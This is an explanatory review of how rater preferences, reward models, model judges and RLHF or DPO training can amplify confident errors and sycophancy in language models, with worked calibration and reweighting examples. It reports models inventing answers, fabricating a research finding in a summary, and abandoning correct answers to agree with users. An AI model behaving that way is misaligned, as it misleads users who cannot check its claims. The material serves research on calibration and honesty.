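# Training feedback loops that reinforce confident errors in language models

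## What counts as a confident error

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many people now use these models to look things up, and the answers are just as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right. One explanation is how developers train and test the models. If people, training methods and tests all favour answers that sound sure, models may end up sounding sure when they are wrong. Whether this happens, and how much, depends a good deal on what "sure" and "wrong" mean.

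In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for on 11 November 2025. None of the models searched the web. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One organization with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Any of the models could have written "I don't know" or asked for context, but none did.

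A confident error is a false answer that a model gives without any sign of doubt, or with a stated or internal probability far above the answer's chance of being right. Declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", is abstention. ChatGPT's reply is a slightly awkward example because it opened by noting that PGGB can mean different things in different contexts. It still counts, because that doubt was about which meaning the user wanted, and the reply presented an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings.

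### Three meanings of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three things, and a model can be high on one and low on another.

One measure of a model's internal confidence is the probability it gives its own words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To score a whole answer, researchers often take the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies a wrong answer as a confident hallucination if it scores at least 0.95. Another measure is how consistently the model answers when asked the same question again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their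 Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 more answers to each question and defined confidence as one minus the share that contradicted the original.

A model can also state its confidence when asked, usually as a percentage. This number reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced it partly to activity inside the model just after the answer, and found that this activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained.

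The last form of confidence is tone, which includes the decision to answer at all. Yona, Aharoni and Geva measure it as the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only from the wording. Tone matters most in practice because, as Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, it is the only form of confidence that users see, since the internal probabilities are hidden.

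A model's tone, its consistency across repeated samples and its stated confidence can disagree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test that asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the correct date is in autumn. Its tone was certain, because each reply was a date with no hedge even though the model was allowed not to answer. But no two dates matched, so the resampling measure gives zero confidence in any of them, though three samples are very few. If a user had asked how sure the model was and it had answered "60%", that number would have matched neither the tone nor the resampling result.

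Confidence is hard to measure because the result can depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text when measuring token probabilities. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. A threshold like 0.95 therefore means little without knowing what text preceded the answer when researchers measured confidence.

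Hedging words are no more consistent. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses words like "perhaps" consistently, even if it uses them in its own way. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the internal confidence behind a given phrase was fairly stable within one kind of task but varied between tasks. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting internal confidence from the phrase rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 across datasets. Reliability also varies by language. On a test of general knowledge, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was about as reliable as token probability in English but clearly less reliable in African languages.

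### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the analogy of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

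ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Take ten answers, five given with 90% confidence and five with 50%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, where zero would be perfect. The two wrong answers in the top row are the clearest confident errors. The three in the bottom row don't count as confident errors, provided the user saw the 50%. ECE takes absolute values, so a reader couldn't tell from the 0.20 alone whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

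More seriously, ECE doesn't measure whether a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this ability discrimination. Five of the ten answers in the table are right, so if the model had attached 50% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the user would have had no idea which five to trust. The common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the table scores 0.6. Attaching 50% to every answer would score 0.5, the same as guessing at random, despite perfect calibration.

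### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training comes in stages, and the stages reward different things.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. None of that text is labeled true or false (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025), so the model learns what fluent writing looks like and learns facts in the process. The resulting model continues text more readily than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

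Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The method is still next-word prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes, but on examples of an assistant answering requests.

The next stage is preference training, in which people, or increasingly other AI models, compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers can use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how much the judges would have liked it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected answers,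 without a reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO also needs less computation because it generates no new answers during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the last step of an openly published recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model tries to solve maths problems or follow instructions that a program can check, and it earns a reward only when its answer passes.

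*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts these training methods by who or what judges the answers, which is the useful distinction for confident errors. A human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, can respond to how an answer sounds. A program that checks only the final answer is unaffected by tone, but if it gives no reward for "I don't know", training does not encourage the model to write it.

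### Hard cases

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, writes "September 10" and happens to be right. This is not an error under the definition, but by OpenAI's calculation, the same guessing would produce a confident error 364 times out of 365. Counting confident errors on a few questions can therefore make a model that guesses look more reliable than it is. Measuring calibration over many answers will reveal the guessing, because the model's confidence will exceed its accuracy.

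Suppose the model writes "I'm not sure, but possibly September 10", and the date is wrong. OpenAI's definition of hallucinations, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", includes this error. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a write-up of notes from a lecture by Kalai, has a broader definition that includes any false information a model outputs. Yona, Geva and Matias would not count the error, because they consider a properly hedged mistake a hypothesis that the user can check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also reserves the word for confident mistakes. Only 35% of the hallucination papers it audited did the same, although 23 of the 24 authors it surveyed thought researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, and four said their own work had done so.

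Because usage is so divided, it is simplest to let "hallucination" keep its broad sense of a plausible but false statement and to use "confident error" for the narrower category. The hedged date is then a hallucination but not a confident error. The hedge must be informative, though. Adding "I may be wrong" to every sentence, true or false, doesn't help the user tell which ones to doubt, and "I'm 90% sure" is overconfident if the model is right half the time.

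Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz. The model answers Canberra when asked neutrally, but here it agrees with the user. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. If the model repeats the claim without hedging, it has also made a confident error. Each can occur without the other. The PGGB answers were confident errors with no user opinion to agree with, and a model can defer to a user while hedging.

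Kim and colleagues offer a workable way to test whether the model "knew" about Canberra. They ask the question again in other words that add no hints, and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version brings out the right answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the mistake a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation. About ten rephrasings give fairly stable labels. The quiz case resembles a semantic illusion, except that an opinion misled the model rather than an accident of phrasing. The distinction matters in practice because teaching the model more facts about Australia would not help it here.

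A related error can occur when a user disagrees with a correct answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", the user replies "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney", and the model apologises and switches. The second answer is a confident error if the model gives it without expressing doubt, and a test that grades only first answers would miss it. Switching would have been right if the user had supplied good evidence or if the first answer had been wrong, but here the model switched only because the user disagreed.

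The term "confident error" describes an answer, regardless of motive. Lying requires a speaker to believe one thing and assert another in order to deceive, and none of the measurements above establishes that. The PGGB answers look much more like confabulation, a medical term for filling gaps with false accounts without intent to deceive. The sycophantic cases come closer to lying because the right answer was available, but a model that can produce "Canberra" in one context and "Sydney" in another has shown inconsistency, which doesn't establish intent to deceive. Confident errors also include what Yona, Geva and Matias call "honest mistakes", where a model's wording matches its internal confidence and both are wrong.

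### When a pressure becomes a loop

Suppose the people who compare answers prefer the ones that sound sure. Their choices train a reward model, which is used to train the assistant, so the assistant comes to sound surer. This pressure runs only from the raters to the assistant. During RLHF, the assistant writes answers, gets scores and changes many times, but if the reward model stays fixed, the assistant's answers can't change the standard used to score them.

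A feedback loop also requires the model's outputs to change the data or judgements that later shape the model. This could happen if users got used to unhedged answers and began to rate careful ones lower, or if a model's confident mistakes ended up in the text that developers use for the next round of pretraining. Developers must then train on the result, so skewed ratings that are never used in training don't create a loop. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluation scores influence which models companies deploy. That influence could be powerful, but a fixed test that keeps selecting confident guessers still doesn't create a loop, because the models' outputs don't change the test.

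A feedback loop can reduce errors. If users catch false answers and rate them down, and developers train on those ratings, the next model should make fewer of them. A loop reinforces confident errors only when those errors change the data or the judgements in a way that makes them more likely after the next round of training.

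## How people judge answers that sound sure

People's reactions can push models towards confident errors only if people trust sure-sounding answers more than their accuracy justifies. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models four-option multiple-choice questions. Answers with phrases like "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. It was therefore reasonable to trust the hedged answers less, but anyone who believed all the certain ones would have been wrong almost half the time.

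The researchers then tested how much people believe the models. They gave 25 people in the US 106 trivia questions about national capitals, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. Nearly 90% relied on replies that opened with certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the ones that opened with a hedge. Participants also took plain openings, such as "The answer is", as a sign of confidence and trusted them as much as emphatic ones. This matters because, unless asked, the nine models said how certain they were in only 5% of their answers.

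The participants never saw an answer, so the test isolates the effect of wording, but they also couldn't reject an answer because it looked wrong. Several later experiments used complete answers. The study was also small, and its models date from 2023.

### Fluent and friendly answers

An answer can sound sure without a phrase like "I'm certain", because it is well written or friendly. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), a Purdue University study of 517 programming questions found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained misinformation, yet people tended to trust them because they were polite and well-spoken.

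Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The equal ratings suggest that accuracy mattered somewhat to users, since otherwise they should have rated the eloquent system higher, but fluency was enough to make up for the errors.

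A conversational manner has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". People usually assume that machines lack human intuition, and the chatty style weakened that assumption. Sundar thinks this is because a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question. Giving people a way to verify the claims restored some of their scepticism. A Russian news report that seems to describe the same experiment, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), puts the sample at 477 adults and adds that only about half used the fact check.

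Whether someone checks an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always fact-checked a chatbot and others never did. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. If the people who never check also rate answers, their ratings will reflect how the answers sound.

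### Wrong advice and the option of not answering

A confident error can also change how sure people are of themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Some participants could ask for the model's answer, which appeared automatically in Study 4, and the rest worked alone. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

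The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Study | Participants in the whole study | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% |

In the conditions without payment, people working alone got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with access to AI got 9.2%. The AI groups also answered more questions, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves.

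In Study 2, people also rated their confidence after each question on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Unanswered questions may have lowered the average without AI, but not by much. People working alone declined 17% of the questions, so even if they had reported zero confidence on all of those, their average on the rest would have been about 36.

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The money made people more careful. In Study 3, those with access to AI asked it for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%. People working for the same money without AI declined 41%.

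These questions were unusually hard for AI. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Following a chatbot's advice is sensible if it is usually right, and nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as often when the advice is good. The experiments also didn't compare confident advice with hedged advice, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from tone. The rise in confidence is the important result for training, because someone who has adopted a false answer and feels fairly sure of it is unlikely to report it as an error.

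### What a click measures

Developers can learn what users think from how users rate answers, which answers they prefer and whether they come back. These signals measure different things, and none directly measures whether an answer is true.

A thumbs-up shows that one user liked one answer enough to click. It comes only from people who bother to rate, and it doesn't compare the answer with an alternative. A developer who counts only likes can also miss a change in what people believe. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) describes an experiment in which 419 people judged genuine text and text with hallucinations, some of them after a warning. The warning made people rate the hallucinations as less accurate and click "dislike" more often, but it barely affected likes and shares.

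A side-by-side choice shows which of two answers the rater preferred, but both could be false. Continued use is an even broader signal, because people return to a product for its speed, price or companionship as well as its accuracy. An error affects continued use only if the user finds out about it.

Users often have no way to find out that a confident answer is wrong. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper. Claude told him the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poems about environmental change from community workshops, and it didn't look at memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper.

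Suppose a student asks what that paper found about memory, and the chatbot offers two replies. One is "I don't know. I can't find a result about memory in that paper." The other states the 27% figure in the tone of an abstract. The first reply is correct, since there is no such result. Suppose also that 100 raters compare the replies. Ten have read the paper, and they all choose "I don't know". Of the other 90, 70% prefer the reply that contains a finding, so the false reply wins by 63 votes to 37.

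More generally, let *k* be the share of raters who can spot the error, and *p* the chance that any other rater picks the falsehood. The falsehood wins a majority whenever

(1 − *k*) × *p* > ½

Let *p* be the share of raters who prefer the confident reply among those who don't know it is wrong. If *p* is 70%, more than about 29% of all raters would have to know better for the honest reply to win, and if *p* is 90%, more than 44% would. That many raters are unlikely to know better when the question is about an obscure paper.

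The other signals would probably favour the false answer too. A student who gets the 27% figure may click thumbs-up, put it in an essay and come back the next day, while one who gets "I don't know" has to look elsewhere and may blame the chatbot. Neither student knows what the paper says, so neither can mark the figure as false.

In real preference data, annotators (the people who compare answers) also disfavor hedging, but only slightly. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They seem to dislike hedges without especially liking bold claims.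 Part of that dislike may be justified, because these counts don't control for accuracy and a hedged answer may be the worse one.

### When people reward doubt or catch errors

In an experiment at Aalborg University, 24 participants generally rated confident answers as more credible, but some became suspicious when the chatbot seemed too sure of itself. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one of them said. Another thought the chatbot seemed honest when it said "I'm not sure". Many also checked the answer against Google's top search result.

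People can also learn how well a chatbot's hedges signal wrong answers. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of the capitals game, this time with full answers and feedback after every round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. For one group of 25 players, the chatbot sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, these players relied on 99% of the certain answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

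Confident errors weakened this skill even after they stopped. A second group saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds and relied on confident wrong answers 73% of the time. The chatbot's wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but these players made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group instead saw five correct but hedged answers, and its players made the right choice 98% of the time once the wording became reliable. Users of real chatbots rarely get feedback after every answer, so they would probably learn more slowly.

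Hedges may stop mattering once people know the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with plain, emphatic and hedged versions of 100 answers, keeping the facts the same. Nine people, three for each version, marked the answers right or wrong using a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. The test was small, and marking an answer right or wrong is different from choosing a favourite, but the result fits the idea that people rely on tone when they have no better evidence. If so, giving raters reference answers, or time to find them, would help more than telling them to ignore the tone.

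### Whether model judges share the bias

The same researchers tested five model judges, language models that grade or compare answers in place of people. Most marked hedged answers down even when they had the reference answer. The left half of the table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers written by GPT-4. The right half shows how often each judge chose the correct answer over a wrong one in a separate test without a reference answer.

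| Judge | Accepts a correct answer: plain | Hedged | Picks the correct answer: both plain | Only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers when they were hedged. GPT-4 Turbo didn't penalise hedges when it graded single answers, but all five judges did when they compared two. Neither the judges nor the human annotators favoured bold claims. When the correct answer was hedged, all five judges picked it slightly more often over an emphatic false answer than over a plainly stated one.

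The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model's answers beat a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, they won 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would have had a good reason to train the model not to hedge.

Developers have replaced all five judges with newer models, and the larger of the five were already less sensitive to hedges, so the numbers may be lower today. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive answers, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges.

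Model judges can also miss errors that users catch. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected to an answer, for example by correcting it or rephrasing the question. They asked two models to improve each answer, once with the user's objection and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the objection, up from 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53%, up from 26%.

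The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better in the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. In the rest, it preferred the unfixed answer or called a tie. One reason may be that the models made more stylistic changes when they had no feedback, and the judge tended to favour such changes.

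Model judges have some of the same trouble as users who don't know the answer. In a version of the experiment with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's answers in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. A model judge is therefore less reliable on the errors that models most need someone else to catch.

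The results from real conversations need some caution, because an answer counted as "fixed" if it dealt with the user's objection, whether or not the user was right. If someone had wrongly insisted that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model that gave in could have been credited with a fix. The automatic check for fixes also agreed poorly with a human annotator on this data. With the planted errors, the check was much more reliable and feedback still helped. Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong raised the share of fixes by 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen. But the feedback on planted errors was always right, because the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint. Real users can be wrong, and they can object only to the errors they notice.

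## How preference training turns judgements into behaviour

Preference training turns people's choices between answers into scores, then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Both steps have short formulas, and a worked example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a large change in what a model writes.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

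P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one unit wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two units wins 88%. Conversely, an answer that wins with probability P leads by ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) units. In the poetry paper example, the invented 27% finding beat "I don't know" by 63 votes to 37, so it led by ln(63 ÷ 37), or about 0.53.

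Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The scores therefore reflect accuracy only as far as those choices do. If most raters can't tell that the 27% figure is invented and prefer it to "I don't know", a reward model that scores it higher has fitted the data correctly.

### From scores to a new model

The next step trains the assistant to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. The usual objective is to maximise

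average score − (1 ÷ β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that a larger β means gentler training.)

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

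The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1. The solution is best because the objective equals a constant minus (1 ÷ β) times the KL divergence from this reweighted model. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are confident errors, and they all score one unit higher than the rest. With β = 1, the errors get a weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, and the other answers keep a weight of 0.8. The share of confident errors rises to 0.54 ÷ 1.34, or about 40%. The table gives the share for other values of β, and for errors that score the same as other answers or one unit lower.

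| β | Errors score one unit more | Same score | Errors score one unit less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 20% | 1% |

The same training multiplies confident errors in the second column but almost eliminates them in the last, where raters catch them. The result also depends on the size of the gap. With the 0.53 lead from the poetry example, the share would rise to 30% at β = 1 and 42% at β = 2.

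The starting model also limits the effect. An error that makes up 1% of answers reaches only 7% at β = 2 in the first case, and an answer the model would never write stays at 0%.

DPO solves the same reweighting formula for the score and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, so it inherits any bias in the comparisons. It can harm calibration even when the preferred answers are right. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning left a small Qwen model well calibrated, while DPO on the same data made its calibration worse. For the trivia and maths questions, each DPO pair compared the reference answer with an empty string, so every comparison favoured answering over not answering. One possible reason for the harm is that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, no finite score gap is large enough when one side always wins, so training keeps widening the gap.

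DPO may also make models worse at detecting their own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 68% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards.

### When a behaviour grows

The worked example gave all confident errors the same score. Real ones vary, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result that covers the general case. Let g measure any behaviour, for instance by being 1 when an answer shows it and 0 otherwise. Then

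change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ average of exp(βr)

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. A behaviour therefore grows exactly when it goes together with exp(βr) in the answers the model already writes. The proof takes only a few lines, because the new average of g is just the old average with each answer weighted by exp(βr).

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, but it holds for any bounded g, including one that marks confident errors. In the example above with β = 1, dividing the covariance of 0.275 by the average weight of 1.344 gives 0.205, which is the rise from 20% to about 40%.

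When training is weak, the behaviour grows if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. As training gets stronger, the exponential weighting increasingly favours the highest scores, so comparing averages can wrongly predict whether the behaviour grows.

Suppose 80% of confident errors are plausible and beat careful answers 65% of the time, while the other 20% are blatant and win only 5% of the time. Confident errors then win 53% of their comparisons with careful answers, but their average score is slightly lower than that of careful answers because a heavy loss counts for more than several narrow wins. If β is below about 0.1, confident errors become a little rarer. At β = 1, blatant errors fall from 4% of all answers to 0.2%, but plausible ones rise from 16% to 27%. Ratings that penalise obvious mistakes can therefore still increase confident errors overall, and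 the remaining errors are harder to spot.

### A test with sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user pushes towards a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. The correcting answers scored higher on the other prompts, where the theory predicts that weak training would make the model less sycophantic.

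One test of the prediction used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself stays the same, but a larger N favours high-scoring answers more strongly. For example, if 20% of the model's answers agreed with the user and those answers always scored highest, selection with N = 4 would pick an agreeing answer 59% of the time. In the experiment, raising N increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

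The best-of-N result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then picked the winning responses. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the instructions may have produced both agreement and a more assertive or encouraging style, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so it had no false belief to correct.

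The theory assumes idealised conditions, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. It also treats every prompt separately. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so a confident tone that earns high scores on easy questions could spread to hard ones.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was before training, and zero if training wouldn't have increased it:

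penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average exp(βr) of agreeing answers ÷ average exp(βr) of correcting answers)

Of all the ways to prevent the increase, this penalty changes the outcome of ordinary training the least. If the 20% in the worked example were agreeing answers, the penalty would be one unit and their share would stay at 20%. The proposal is theoretical, although earlier work by other researchers found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. Adapting it to confident errors would require knowing which answers are false, which raters often don't know.

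### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer known to be better, from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They added a line to each answer with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In some comparisons they used two copies of the same answer, so that only the score differed.

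The table gives the results for two reward models and for Tülu 2 DPO, an assistant whose probabilities can serve as scores. The third row shows the second reward model after a correction described below.

| Model | Picks the better answer, no confidence given | Picks the better answer when it has low confidence and the worse one high | Scores the high-confidence copy higher: better answers | Worse answers |
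|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama 3 reward model, corrected | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |
| Tülu 2 DPO | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

A useful reward model would reward high confidence in good answers and penalize it in bad ones. ArmoRM rewarded it in almost every answer, and adding a single line reversed most of the model's correct choices.

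Preference data rarely contains numerical confidence scores, so this bias probably comes from how reward models score wording. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), when Zhou and colleagues tested reward models, plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, and hedged statements got negative scores. If wording does explain the bias, "Confidence: 2" may score poorly mainly because it reads like a hedge.

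Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one at the top of a current leaderboard. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time.

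Neither standard RLHF nor DPO corrects stated confidence that has become inaccurate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues formally that if the reward rises with stated confidence, and no part of it compares that confidence with whether the answer was right, the best strategy is to state more confidence than the true probability of being right. The KL term in the objective only keeps the model near its starting point, whether or not that was well calibrated.

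### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. Both change the reward in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers that each appear with a high and a low confidence score. The model learns to favour the high score for preferred answers and the low score for rejected ones. The retrained model, shown in the corrected row of the table above, favoured the high score for 64% of the better answers and only 38% of the worse ones, and it was almost as good as before at picking the better answer.

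The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the answer without it and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

new reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

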